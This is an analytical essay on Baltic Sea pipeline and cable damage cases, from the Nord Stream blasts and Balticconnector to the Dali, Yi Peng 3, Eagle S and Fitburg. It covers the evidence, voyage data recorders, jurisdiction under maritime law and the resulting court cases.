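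Routine records link the yacht to a particular man. A driver collected several people and their diving equipment from the *Andromeda* on 23 September. The crew had avoided AIS and a logbook, but Polish border data show the driver's minibus entering Ukraine that evening. One passenger carried a Ukrainian passport whose number belonged to a woman. Experts compared its photograph with the one in the genuine passport of a Ukrainian officer, whom German courts call Serhii K., and concluded with near certainty that both showed the same person. Most of this evidence came from people and agencies with no stake in the case, and it would be hard for a suspect to alter afterwards.

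No individual suspect was publicly known until 14 August 2024, when German media reported an arrest warrant for Volodymyr Z., a Ukrainian diving instructor who had already left Poland for Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Warrant issued for Ukrainian diving instructor over Nord Stream pipeline attacks* (2024) describes two other diving instructors among his alleged accomplices. Polish police arrested him in 2025 after he returned, but in October a Polish court refused to hand him over to Germany. Großwald's *German Federal Prosecutor Indicts a Ukrainian Over the Nord Stream Sabotage* (2026) reports that the judge called acts against an aggressor's infrastructure "military actions of a sabotage nature".

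Italian police arrested Serhii K. on 21 August 2025. He fought extradition, but Italy's highest court approved it in November. His lawyers then argued in Germany that a foreign state had obviously ordered the attack, which would give him the immunity officials have for acts of state. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) agreed that a state was probably behind it, citing the military explosive, the authentic identity documents with false names, the professional execution and the political aim. But it held that this immunity doesn't cover covert acts of violence that violate another state's sovereignty. It also held that the pipelines were civilian objects, even though Russia earned money from them.

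The Polish and German judges both treated the Nord Stream damage as sabotage but disagreed on whether it was a crime. An investigator can therefore establish the cause and a probable sponsor without settling how the law classifies the act.

The case for state control is weaker than the case for sabotage. Der Spiegel, whose reporters checked the accounts of people who took part, describes an improvised group with a budget of under $300,000. An operation that cheap would not have needed a state's money, though military training and high-grade forged papers do point towards a state. Prosecutors went further than the court when they charged Serhii K. on 30 June 2026, alleging that he and his six accomplices acted "on the orders of state authorities in Ukraine" (Ford 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). Ukraine denies involvement, and its prosecutor general offered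 Germany a joint investigation team in July (Taha 2026, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*).

The trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. The charges include causing an explosion and a war crime against civilian infrastructure. Serhii K. denies taking part and says he was in Ukraine at the time, which makes the border records and photographs important. DW reports that he allegedly incriminated himself in phone calls that police intercepted while he was in custody in Italy. His lawyers asked the court to drop the case because Ukrainian secrecy rules forbid him, as a former officer, to discuss it even with them. The judges refused, ruling that a foreign state's service rules don't limit a defendant's right to speak in Germany.

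Access to the files is also in dispute. Lawyers for the pipeline operators, which the Russian state company Gazprom controls, have seen investigation files through a claim for €50,000 in damages. *Nord-Stream-Vertreter erhielten Einblick in sensible Akten* (Stöber, 2026) quotes a defence lawyer who complains that the defence had no such access during the extradition case in Italy.

By early December the court had held almost a third of its planned hearings. *Следствие подвели* (Бойков and Костина, 2026), an article in the pro-government Russian daily Izvestia, reports that hearings will run until June 2027 and that the court has set no date for a verdict. Until the verdict, the finding against Serhii K. is one of strong suspicion, which in German law means that he very probably did it. That is enough to detain him but not to convict him. In August police in Croatia arrested another man whom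 Germany wants over the blasts, and he has applied for asylum there.

### Balticconnector: a tremor and an anchor

In the early hours of 8 October 2023, the operators of Balticconnector saw its pressure drop from about 34 bar to 12 bar and closed the valves. A telecommunications cable between Estonia and Sweden had also been damaged. Because the Nord Stream explosions had happened only about a year earlier, many people assumed a bomb was responsible. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute, reported on 10 October that it had detected a probable explosion in the area at 01:20, with a magnitude of about 1.0.

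The Balticconnector signal was far weaker than those off Bornholm. An event of magnitude 1.0 releases roughly a ninetieth of the energy of one of magnitude 2.3. Seismologists in Helsinki doubted that it was an explosion. A gas pipe that breaks under pressure can produce a small tremor without any explosive, so the seismic record couldn't show whether an explosion or an impact broke the pipe.

Underwater pictures were more useful. The commander of the Estonian navy said the pipe looked as if someone had torn it from the side, and that its concrete coating had broken off there. By 11 October Finnish police had found no sign of explosives and were describing the cause as an outside mechanical force, but they had not yet found the object responsible.

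Police compared ships' AIS tracks with the time and place of the damage. On 17 October they named two vessels that had been in the area, the Russian cargo ship *Sevmorput* and the Hong Kong-registered container ship *Newnew Polar Bear*. The *Newnew Polar Bear* soon became the main suspect. Its track crossed the pipeline at about the time of the damage, and photographs from later in its voyage showed that it was missing an anchor. On 24 October police announced that they had raised a six-tonne anchor, with one arm broken off, a few metres from the rupture. A drag trail 1.5 to 4 metres wide led across the seabed to the damaged pipe.

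The damage to the Swedish cable also fits a dragged anchor, because the ship was heading east towards St Petersburg and its anchor would have reached the cable before the pipeline. A Russian cable in the Gulf of Finland broke at around the same time. This counts slightly against a Russian plot, though a saboteur dragging an anchor across a crowded seabed could have hit the cable unintentionally.

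### China's account and the Hong Kong case

The crew did not cooperate with Finnish police, and the ship sailed home by the Arctic route. On the high seas, a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has primary jurisdiction over it, so China controlled access to the crew, the ship and its records. In August 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese investigation had concluded that the ship caused the damage by accident in a strong storm.

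China's admission about the ship is convincing because it went against China's interest and matched physical evidence that Finland already held. Its claim about the storm is harder to assess because it served China's interest and depended on records that outsiders had not examined. Estonia's defence minister found it hard to understand how a captain could fail to notice a dragging anchor for so long. The suspicion is reasonable, but an innocent crew can misread the signs. In 2002, the captain of the *Aconcagua* noticed his ship slowing and blamed the wind.

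Hong Kong charged the captain, Wan Wenguo, with criminal damage in May 2025. Mok (2026) recounts in *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* that Wan first indicated he would plead guilty, while prosecutors and the judge argued over how to handle a case without local precedent. Wan changed his mind in January 2026. Mok (2026) reports in *Another Update to the Legal Proceedings About the Balticconnector* that the trial resumed on 10 August.

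On 18 November 2026 prosecutors dropped the damage charge for lack of evidence. Local media reported that the prosecutors could not get key witnesses from mainland China to the trial, according to Demokraatti's *Kaasuputkikatkojaksi epäilty kapteeni vapautui syytteistä* (2026). The captain had spent about a year and a half in custody. He had admitted a lesser offence, sailing in the Baltic with deficient anchor equipment and papers. Finnish police still suspect that his ship's anchor broke the pipeline.

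The outcome is weak evidence that the damage was an accident, because prosecutors who can't produce their witnesses have to drop a charge whether or not the defendant is guilty. The admission about the anchor equipment is slightly stronger evidence, because poor equipment makes an accidental drop more likely, though the captain had an obvious reason to prefer that charge to the other.

### Why an anchor leaves intent open

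The table measures from the day each pipeline failed.

| | Nord Stream | Balticconnector |
|---|---|---|
| Physical cause | Explosions after 1 day, explosive residue after 53 days | Outside mechanical force after 3 days, anchor after 16 days |
| Finding on intent | Sabotage, after 53 days | None after three years |
| Named suspect | A man, after almost 23 months | A ship after 9 days, its captain after 19 months |
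| Criminal case, December 2026 | Trial under way | Damage charge dropped |

An explosive charge on a pipeline shows intent because there is almost no innocent way for one to get there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only one pipeline rupture in a thousand is sabotage, and that investigators would find fresh military explosive on the broken pipe in half of all bombings but in only one innocent rupture in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5/0.00001, or 50,000, which turns odds of about 1 to 1,000 into about 50 to 1 in favour of sabotage. That should convince even someone who started out very sceptical. A timer is further evidence of intent, since somebody had to set it.

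When an anchor damages a pipeline, a careless crew and a hostile one can leave the same traces. More work on the seabed can make investigators more certain which anchor did it without changing the odds that it was deliberate. Only evidence of what the crew knew can change those odds, such as a bridge recording, engine orders after the ship slowed, or messages from ashore. That evidence is aboard the ship or with its owner.

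Getting to the ship in time therefore matters more in an anchor case than in a bombing. Mok contrasts the Hong Kong result with that of the *Fitburg*, a later anchor case in which a Finnish court jailed two crew members in November 2026. Mok argues that the countries that suffer the damage should act themselves. Finland had little chance to do so with the *Newnew Polar Bear*, which had called at St Petersburg and sailed on before police raised its anchor.

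## Two ships and their recorders: the Dali and the Yi Peng 3

Chinese investigators had access to the *Newnew Polar Bear*'s crew and records, but Finnish police did not. Two other cases show more clearly how much that access matters. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and brought down a bridge in Baltimore. American investigators could examine the ship, question the crew and copy the data from its recorder. Eight months later the *Yi Peng 3*, a Chinese bulk carrier, dragged its anchor over two Baltic cables, and Swedish investigators were allowed only one hurried visit, a month afterwards.

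### What a voyage data recorder stores, and who may read it

A voyage data recorder is a ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, set the current standard in *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012). Recorders log the ship's position, speed and heading, the radar picture, the depth of water, AIS data, alarms and radio calls. They also log each rudder and engine order with the response, and record conversation on the bridge. Investigators can therefore compare what the ship did with what the crew ordered and said.

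The list leaves out the anchor and its winch. In a cable case, investigators would have to infer that an anchor was released from other entries, such as a loss of speed while the engine order stayed the same.

A recorder keeps its data in three places. A protected capsule fixed to the ship and a second capsule that floats free if the ship sinks each hold at least the last 48 hours. A store inside the ship holds at least 30 days, after which new data may overwrite the old. These minimums apply to recorders fitted since July 2014; the older standard required only 12 hours. If the ship loses all power, a battery keeps the bridge microphones recording for two hours, but the standard doesn't require any other recording to continue.

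The shipowner owns the recorder and everything on it, under IMO guidelines that appear in the Liberia Maritime Authority's *Voyage Data Recorder, SVDR and Casualty Investigations* (2018). During an inquiry the investigator takes custody of the original data and arranges to have it read, and the owner gets a copy. Other states' access depends on national law and the IMO's casualty code. The guidelines make the owner responsible for saving the data, through standing orders on board, because an investigator would rarely arrive in time to save it. This works well when the crew want to know what went wrong, but if they are suspects, it relies on them to preserve the evidence against themselves.

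### Which state leads the inquiry

The IMO's Casualty Investigation Code, which has bound states since 2010, makes the flag state mainly responsible for ensuring that every "very serious" casualty is investigated. These are casualties that involve a death, the loss of the ship or severe harm to the environment. If the casualty happened in another country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, the two states consult on who will lead. Farther out, the flag state normally leads. Other states with a substantial interest may take part or hold separate inquiries, but the code doesn't give them the right to board the ship.

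The code fits cable damage badly. Damage to marine infrastructure counts as a casualty only if it could seriously endanger a ship or a person, which a broken data cable hardly ever does. The code also excludes acts intended to cause harm, so whether it applies may depend on intent, which the inquiry is trying to establish. The Record's *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break* notes that the flag state does not necessarily lead when people suspect a crime, but police from another country still need a legal way onto the ship.

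### How investigators found the Dali's loose wire

At about 01:29 on 26 March 2024 the *Dali*, a Singapore-flagged ship 300 metres long, struck a pier of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge fell into the river, and six road workers died. In video of the crash, the ship's lights go out, come back and go out again as it turns towards the pier. Within hours, people on social media were calling the crash deliberate, and the American broadcaster Alex Jones said a cyberattack was probable. The FBI said the same day that it had no specific and credible information pointing to terrorism.

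The video could not settle whether the Dali had been hacked. A hacked ship and a ship with a bad electrical connection would both go dark and swing off course, so the footage barely shifted the odds between them. Any judgment had to rest mainly on the base rate, and ships lose power from ordinary faults far more often than from attacks.

Because the ship was in American waters, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could lead the safety investigation, and Singapore's investigators took part. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), a synopsis of the findings, gives the sequence of failures:

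1. A signal wire in the main switchboard, which the investigators called Wire 1, lost contact with its terminal block, a small plastic connector. A high-voltage breaker then opened.
2. The breaker had fed the transformer that supplied the ship's low-voltage power, so the lights, the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pump all stopped.
3. The main engine shut itself down because its designers had set it to stop when cooling-water pressure fell.
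4. A crew member closed the breakers by hand and restored low-voltage power after 58 seconds. In automatic mode this would have taken 10.
5. The pump supplying fuel to the two running generators did not restart by itself. The generators lost fuel pressure, and the ship blacked out again.

The *Dali* had also blacked out twice in port the day before. The fuel pump caused both the second blackout in port and the second one under way, but the wire caused the first one under way. The obvious guess of a single recurring fault would therefore have been half right.

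Finding the wire was slow because the ship has miles of wiring and thousands of connections. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, compared it to hunting for one loose rivet on the Eiffel Tower, according to Insurance Journal's *Single Loose Wire Led to Blackout That Caused Dali Crash* (2025). ABC News' *Loose electrical cable found on ship that caused Baltimore bridge collapse*, citing documents the NTSB released in September 2024, reports that when investigators then disconnected the suspect cable, they set off a blackout similar to the one before the crash.

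The test proved that a disconnected wire could black out the ship, but not that one had done so that night. A second discovery supplied much of the missing evidence. Someone had fitted a printed plastic label too close to the tip of Wire 1, and its thickness had kept the wire from going fully into its block. The wire could therefore have come loose without anyone touching it. A saboteur with access to the switchboard could have pulled a wire out, but he would have had to choose one that was already badly seated, and to do so minutes before the ship reached the bridge. The evidence is several times more probable under a fault than under an attack, and the base rate also favours a fault.

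The ship's owner and operator sued the builder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, in August 2025, claiming that the switchboard's design left its connections insecure. They have an interest in blaming the builder, but the NTSB also found the weakness in those connections. The dispute is over whose fault it was.

### What the Dali's recorder missed

The Dali's recorder helped investigators reconstruct the timing of events and the crew's response, and the NTSB called its data integral to the inquiry. But it stopped logging speed, thrust, steering and position while the power was out, when investigators most wanted that data. It also mixed several bridge microphones into shared channels, which made it hard for investigators to separate voices from alarms, and it did not capture the engine room's side of telephone calls with the bridge.

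None of this was much of a breach. The NTSB found that the recorder generally complied with the international rules, which require only bridge audio when the power fails. The NTSB therefore aimed its recommendations at the rules. It wants recorders to keep logging every sensor that still has power in a blackout, to capture engine-room calls and to store each microphone separately. (Designers of records for AI agents have to make a similar choice about what must keep recording when the system itself is failing.)

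Investigators determined the cause from the switchboard, which they could open, photograph and test. That took time even with everyone's cooperation. They had identified the loose cable within six months, but the board adopted its probable cause only on 18 November 2025, almost 20 months after the accident. The 259-page final report followed in December, according to KSL's *Misplaced wire label, other mishaps likely caused collision, Baltimore bridge collapse*. *Loose Wire, Fatal Consequences* (Schuler, 2025) quotes the report's conclusion, the same one the board had announced in November, that the blackout was caused by a signal wire left loose by a badly installed label.

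### The Yi Peng 3: a month of waiting

Two data cables failed in the Baltic on 17 and 18 November 2024, one between Lithuania and Sweden and the other between Finland and Germany. Suspicion soon fell on the *Yi Peng 3*, which had recently left a Russian port. It anchored in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. According to researchers at the Stockholm institute SIPRI, it lay there for weeks among Danish, German and Swedish coastguard vessels while the three governments waited for China's permission to send police and prosecutors aboard.

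Swedish investigators had little legal authority. Andersson, Jerdén and von Sydow (2025), of the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, place the cable breaks in Swedish territorial waters. A Reuters report, carried as Free Malaysia Today's *Swedish probe finds no conclusive evidence of deliberate cable damage* (2025), places them in Sweden's economic waters, the zone beyond, and the investigators also treated the incident as outside Swedish territory. The difference matters because within 12 nautical miles Sweden would have had a claim to share or lead the inquiry. Farther out, China led it, and the crew could ignore Swedish requests to bring the ship back.

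People reached conclusions long before anyone could inspect the ship. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said he assumed sabotage, according to MarineLink. gCaptain's *Russia now primary suspect in Yi Peng 3 Baltic Sea cable incident* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Western intelligence services thought Russian intelligence had "induced" the Chinese captain to use the anchor. Those services may have had intercepts or sources to support this, but they have published none, so outsiders can't assess the claim.

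Denmark eventually brokered a visit on 19 December, run by Chinese officials, for representatives of Sweden, Finland, Germany and Denmark. The Swedish Police announced that week, in *Observer role for Police on Chinese vessel*, that officers would take no investigative measures on board. Investigators from the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK) also attended. They conducted a few interviews while Chinese officials were in the room, and China did not let anyone record them. They got neither the recorder data nor the surveillance camera images. Bad weather cut the visit short, and they had no time to test the anchor winch (windlass), the closest equivalent on this ship to the *Dali*'s switchboard.

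The recorder may well have had no data left from the anchor drag. The ship began dragging its anchor around midnight at the start of 17 November and stopped about a day and a half later, 31 days before the visit. If the recorder had kept running and nobody had saved the data, even one with the longest memory in the standard, 30 days, would have overwritten the whole drag. One built to the older standard would have overwritten it in 12 hours.

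On 18 November, however, the crew found during an inspection that the anchor's chain stopper was open, which gave them good reason to think something had gone wrong. Under the IMO guidelines, the owner's standing orders should have led them to save the recording. If they did, Chinese investigators could have read it. Failing to save it would be only weak evidence against the crew, since innocent crews also forget.

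### Two scenarios for the anchor

SHK published its report on 15 April 2025. It was certain that the *Yi Peng 3* had dragged its port (left-hand) anchor for a day and a half over 180 nautical miles, or about 330 kilometres. That is an average of 5 knots, which agrees with the ship-tracking data. Lloyd's List's *‘Rushed’ Swedish investigation says no evidence bulker deliberately damaged cable* gives the ship's speed as 9 knots shortly before midnight on 16 November, just over 6 knots 19 minutes later, and 3.8 knots at one point.

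SHK considered two explanations and could rule out neither. The crew may have released the anchor on purpose to damage seabed infrastructure, or it may have come loose because they had secured it badly or not at all. Much of the evidence in the table comes from SHK, but the points about the stopper bolt, the brake and the crew change come from Richard Smale, a former deck officer who manages ship tracking at Lloyd's List Intelligence and commented on the report.

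| Evidence | What it counts against | Why it is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| The ship did not slow down first, which put anyone working the windlass at risk | Deliberate release | Slowing down near the cables would have shown up on AIS |
| The windlass and chain box had no damage | Accidental release | Nobody had time to test the windlass |
| The drag lasted a day and a half without discovery | Accidental release | Crews have misread a dragging anchor before |
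| The chain stopper was open and its bolt was intact | A closed stopper that broke under load | The crew may never have closed it, or someone may have opened it |
| The brake band showed no friction marks | A brake that slipped | The crew may have left it slack, or someone may have released it |
| Almost the whole crew had joined on 11 October, new to the ship | Neither scenario | New crews make mistakes, but Smale thinks so complete a change is unusual |

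The stopper and the brake make it unlikely that properly secured equipment failed, but they don't show whether the crew neglected the equipment or deliberately opened it. The *Aconcagua* investigators in 2002 also found an unused chain stopper, and that case was an accident. Smale replies that competent officers would be very unlikely to overlook these checks several times in a row, after departure and again before heavy weather.

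His main objection is to the idea that the crew dragged the anchor for a day and a half without noticing, which he calls "highly implausible". The anchor weighed 7,875 kg, and 330 metres of chain at roughly 130 kg a metre brought the total to just over 50 tonnes. That weight would have slowed the ship noticeably, and the chain would have scraped and banged against the hull. With the anchor dragging on the left, the ship would probably also have needed constant extra rudder to the right to hold course. A recorder logs rudder orders, so anyone with the data could have checked this.

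Officers commonly stand four-hour watches, so the drag would have spanned about nine of them. As an illustration, if each watch had an even chance of missing the signs and the watches were independent, all nine would miss them one time in 512. But the watches weren't independent. An officer who had blamed the weather or the engine for the low speed would pass that explanation on to the next officer, who would then have less reason to look for another. The true chance that all nine missed the signs is surely much higher than one in 512, though still probably low.

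Smale's argument is also about what the crew knew, whereas SHK's two scenarios are about how the anchor came down. The anchor might have come loose by accident, and an officer might have noticed some hours later and sailed on, perhaps for fear of blame. That would be strange, since raising the anchor would have saved fuel and time, and the crew would still be guilty of something, though not of a planned attack. The evidence that makes an innocent, oblivious crew unlikely is therefore weaker evidence that someone ordered the cables cut.

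### Why "no evidence of intent" is not evidence of an accident

Sweden's report on the Yi Peng 3 produced headlines on the same day that point in opposite directions. Associated Press' *Swedish report finds no evidence a Chinese-flagged ship intentionally damaged Baltic Sea* (2025) seems to clear the ship, but its second sentence explains that investigators had too little information to tell whether the damage was intentional. Jones (2025), in *Sweden says no proof Chinese ship meant to damage cables*, has a similar headline, while The Record's headline used the phrase "cannot rule out sabotage". All three are accurate, and a headline saying that Sweden had no conclusive evidence of an accident would be too.

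Finding no proof of sabotage is stronger evidence against it when the search was more likely to find proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full inquiry would find proof of intent in 70% of deliberate cases, that a restricted visit like SHK's would find it in 5%, and that neither would ever find it in an accident. Someone who starts at even odds should lower the probability of sabotage to 23% if a full inquiry finds nothing, but only to 49% if the restricted visit finds nothing. The Swedish result gave people little reason to change their minds, which may be why so many of them read it as confirming what they already thought.

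Jonas Bäckstrand, SHK's head of investigations, leaned towards an accident. In Maritime Danmark's *Ingen beviser mod Yi Peng 3*, he says that much points that way and that anyone acting deliberately would do it in a way that limited the chance of discovery. His view is reasonable given how many cables careless crews break every year. Andersson and colleagues think several factors suggest sabotage but accept that an accident remains possible. With so little evidence from the ship, they and Bäckstrand probably disagree mostly because they started from different assumptions.

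An inquiry can produce positive evidence of an accident, as Sweden's had two months before SHK reported. After a cable between Sweden and Latvia broke in January 2025, Swedish authorities seized the *Vezhen*, a cargo ship flagged in Malta, a fellow EU member. Prosecutors released it about a week later. The Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Prosecutor revokes decision on seized ship* attributes the break to a combination of weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship, so the finding did not rest on the absence of any sign of a plot. When the inquiry closed that October, the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025) credited the quick action that had secured evidence early. Finnish authorities had likewise seized the tanker *Eagle S* soon after cables broke on Christmas Day 2024, and its recorder data later became evidence in a trial.

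SHK decided against any further inquiry into the *Yi Peng 3* because the incident had happened in international waters and the ship was Chinese. Police in Sweden, Finland and Lithuania had also set up a joint investigation, and the Swedish prosecutor Henrik Söderman still had a sabotage case open when SHK reported in April 2025. Swedish prosecutors do not appear to have announced charges or closed the case since then. Söderman's case is difficult because the ship sailed in December 2024 with its crew and recorder aboard, and the Swedish police who had boarded it had no authority to question anyone.

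## Accident or intent on the Eagle S and the Fitburg

On 25 December 2024, soon after the *Yi Peng 3* sailed home, the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and cut a power cable and four data cables. This time investigators boarded at once. On 31 December 2025 the cargo ship *Fitburg* damaged two data cables in the same gulf. Both ships had just left Russian ports. Finland seized each of them and tried three officers of the *Eagle S* and two men from the *Fitburg* in Helsinki for the same offence. The district court dismissed the *Eagle S* case in October 2025 and sentenced both *Fitburg* men to prison in November 2026.

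Police knew within hours which ship to suspect in each case. The trials were about what the crews knew.

| | *Eagle S* | *Fitburg* |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor gear | Worn and badly repaired; the court found that it had failed | In working order, the court found |
| Where the drag began | In Finland's economic zone | Between St Petersburg and the edge of Russian waters |
| Length of the drag | About 90 km | About 130 km |
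| Drop in speed | "Significant", according to the charge; the officers blamed the engine and the weather | Reports of the verdict mention none |
| Answer to the first radio call | Both anchors up and secured (false) | No problems aboard (false) |
| Conduct afterwards | Sailed on for about three and a half hours, cutting four more cables | Sailed on for about two hours |
| What the charge left out | Any intent to cut cables | Who lowered the anchor |
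| Result by December 2026 | Dismissed, then reopened on appeal | Two prison sentences, under appeal |

### How the Eagle S lost its anchor

Several devices normally hold an unused anchor in place. On the *Eagle S*, these were a friction brake on the windlass, a chain stopper with a latch, and a steel cable threaded through the chain as a backup. Helsinki District Court's *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) gives the prosecutors' account of their condition. The brake was worn out. The stopper's latch was loose, and someone had tried to hold it down with a turnbuckle, a screw device for tightening a line, but a corroded pin in the turnbuckle's fastening snapped under load. The steel cable had rusted, and the crew had fastened it to the windlass frame instead of the proper hook.

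Long neglect had weakened all of these devices, so when one gave way, the others could not hold an anchor of more than ten tonnes.

The judgment also contains the prosecutors' timeline, in Finnish time:

- **12.26:** The anchor damages EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia.
- **15.20:** Finnish authorities ask by radio about the anchors. Two officers reply that both are up and secured.
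- **18.04:** The anchor damages a data cable belonging to the Finnish company Elisa.
- **18.31:** It damages a second data cable, owned by the Citic telecom group.
- **18.40:** It damages another Elisa cable.
- **18.44:** It damages C-Lion1, the cable to Germany that had also failed in November.
- **18.50:** The crew haul in the chain on the authorities' orders. The anchor breaks off, and investigators later find it on the seabed.

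The Star's *Suspects blame technical faults for Baltic Sea cable breaches* (2025) reports that the second officer called the incident "a normal marine accident", caused by bad weather and a mechanical malfunction. All three officers denied knowing that the anchor was down, and said the chief engineer had blamed the loss of speed on mechanical trouble. The first officer began his watch at 15.00 Finnish time, 20 minutes before the radio call, and said he was given that explanation when he took over. He said he had answered the call in good faith, because nobody had lowered an anchor since departure and he could not see the anchor from the bridge.

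His story is somewhat plausible, because one watch can pass a wrong explanation to the next, as may have happened on the *Yi Peng 3*. But the authorities had asked specifically about the anchors, and someone could have walked to the bow to check them. Prosecutors also argued that nobody had presented evidence of engine trouble, according to The Maritime Executive's *Testimony Completed in Eagle S Sabotage Trial in Finland*.

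Some people doubted that the anchor had fallen. An expert told the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset that an anchor that breaks loose at full speed takes its whole chain with it, so the crew must have lowered this one under control. This argument has some support, since the crew still had a chain to haul in at 18.50. But the prosecutors did not allege that anyone had lowered the anchor, even though Finnish police, a technical firm and the transport agency had all examined the ship. The judges accepted that the gear had failed, and no party to the trial had a reason to argue otherwise.

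In the indictment, the prosecutors called the officers' neglect intentional, but they did not claim that the officers wanted to cut cables or had acted on anyone's orders. Under Finnish law, a person can cause a result intentionally without wanting it if he regards it as certain or quite probable. The prosecutors argued that the faults were visible to the naked eye, so the officers must have expected the anchor to fall in ordinary seas and cause serious damage in a shallow gulf full of charted cables.

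### Article 97 and the dismissal

The anchor fell in Finland's exclusive economic zone, the belt beyond the territorial sea where a coastal state controls resources but has little power over passing ships. The judges therefore had to decide whether Finnish criminal law applied before considering whether the officers were guilty.

Finnish law treats a crime as committed in Finland if the harm that defines it occurs there. The main charge, aggravated criminal mischief, required particularly serious danger to energy supply or a comparable function of society. A witness from the Finnish grid operator Fingrid compared the loss of EstLink 2 to losing a nuclear power station. But the Energy Authority thought the worst outcome would have been rolling blackouts of a few hours, and only if other large failures had coincided with cold, windless weather. The cable had also been carrying power out of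 Finland when it broke. The judges decided that the danger was too small for that charge, but the companies' losses were enough for a lesser one, aggravated criminal damage.

Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea then blocked the lesser charge as well. Under it, only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own country may prosecute crew over a collision "or any other incident of navigation" on the high seas or in an economic zone. The rule is a reaction to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which an international court let Turkey try a French officer over a collision at sea. Shipping nations did not want captains tried in foreign courts for accidents, so they changed the law by treaty.

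The convention does not define an "incident of navigation". The judges relied on a 1956 commentary by the UN's International Law Commission, which gave damage to a submarine cable as an example. They also used a 2020 arbitration over the *Enrica Lexie*, a tanker whose Italian guards had shot two Indian fishermen. The arbitrators held that an incident of navigation must involve the movement or manoeuvring of a ship. A falling anchor on a moving ship fits that description, so only the Cook Islands, where the *Eagle S* was registered, or Georgia and India, the officers' home countries, could prosecute. The court dismissed the case on 3 October 2025, and Finland had to pay almost €193,000 of the officers' legal costs.

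Legal writers had suggested that Article 97 might not protect a crew that dragged an anchor to cut cables. The judges noted the suggestion and pointed out that nobody had alleged such intent. The prosecutors could probably have avoided Article 97 by alleging a plan to cut the cables, but the broken gear was evidence against such a plan.

### The appeal ruling of 2026

The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* quotes Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, who had warned that ships whose flag states did not care could now break cables without consequences. It also reports that the Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the dismissal of the case against the Eagle S officers. *The Eagle S case* (Conradi and Bräysy, 2026) dates the ruling to 27 August 2026.

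According to a summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime law cases, the appeal judges accepted that the unexpected fall of the anchor, and the damage it caused, could count as an incident of navigation. But an "incident" in this sense is like a collision, whose consequences nobody intends. In the prosecutors' account, the crew gave the authorities a false answer at 15.20 and then dragged the anchor for more than three hours without slowing down or checking it. The judges held that this could no longer be an incident of navigation. If the crew had stopped when the authorities called, at least the last four cables would have survived.

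The ruling doesn't establish that the officers knew about the anchor. The judges decided whether Finland could try the conduct described in the charge, and no court has yet decided whether the charge is true. Most of the money claimed is for damage done before the call. The owners of EstLink 2 want about €105 million from the three officers, and that cable broke almost three hours before anyone asked about the anchor. The crew's behaviour after 15.20 may show what they knew by then, but it is weaker evidence of what they knew at 12.26.

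A full trial may never happen, because the officers have left Finland and The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* describes their return as unlikely. The ruling immediately affected the *Fitburg* case, which went to trial twelve days later.

### The trail behind the Fitburg

On the morning of 31 December 2025, Elisa reported a fault on a cable between Finland and Estonia, and the Swedish company Arelion soon reported another. The coastguard narrowed its search from three ships to the *Fitburg* within hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Prosecutes Captain and Bosun in Anchor Dragging Incident*. The Turkish-owned ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and was carrying steel from St Petersburg to Israel. The Maritime Executive's *Captain and Boatswain Go on Trial in Finland for Anchor Dragging Incident* reports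 that the crew told the border guard by radio that they had no problems. A helicopter crew then saw that an anchor seemed to be down, and the authorities ordered the ship to stop and raise it.

Police connected the ship to the damage within days. By 4 January they had found drag marks running for tens of kilometres to the Elisa cable (Schuler, 2026, *Finland Says Ship Dragged Anchor for ‘Tens of Kilometers’*). They also raised the ship's damaged starboard anchor from the sea and compared it with the seabed surveys, MTV Uutiset reported.

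Unlike in the *Eagle S* case, the court in the *Fitburg* case found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor had been up when the ship left St Petersburg the day before, according to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026). The drag trail ran back to the edge of Russian territorial waters, so the anchor must have gone down somewhere between the port and there.

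The transport agency Traficom, which had detained the *Eagle S* in January 2025 until its faults were fixed, began inspecting the *Fitburg* on the day of the seizure. It found ten minor deficiencies in fire safety, emergency preparedness, the engine room and general upkeep. Ten is quite a lot, since Traficom recorded 139 deficiencies in 2024 across the 64 inspections that found any, or about two per inspection. The inspectors still considered the *Fitburg* fit to sail once the crew had fixed the faults.

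### What the court inferred about the crew

On 5 November 2026 the court sentenced the Russian captain, Andrei Maksimenko, to three and a half years in prison and the Azerbaijani boatswain, Vusal Majidov, to two years and ten months. A boatswain is the senior deckhand and usually looks after the anchor gear. The two men must also pay about €1.9 million in damages, and the captain another €85,000, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026).

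The headline uses the word "sabotage", and the Reuters report under it translates the offence as "aggravated sabotage". The same Finnish offence, *törkeä tuhotyö*, is "aggravated criminal mischief" in the English version of the *Eagle S* judgment. English readers who compared the headlines might have thought that prosecutors had accused the *Fitburg* crew of a different crime.

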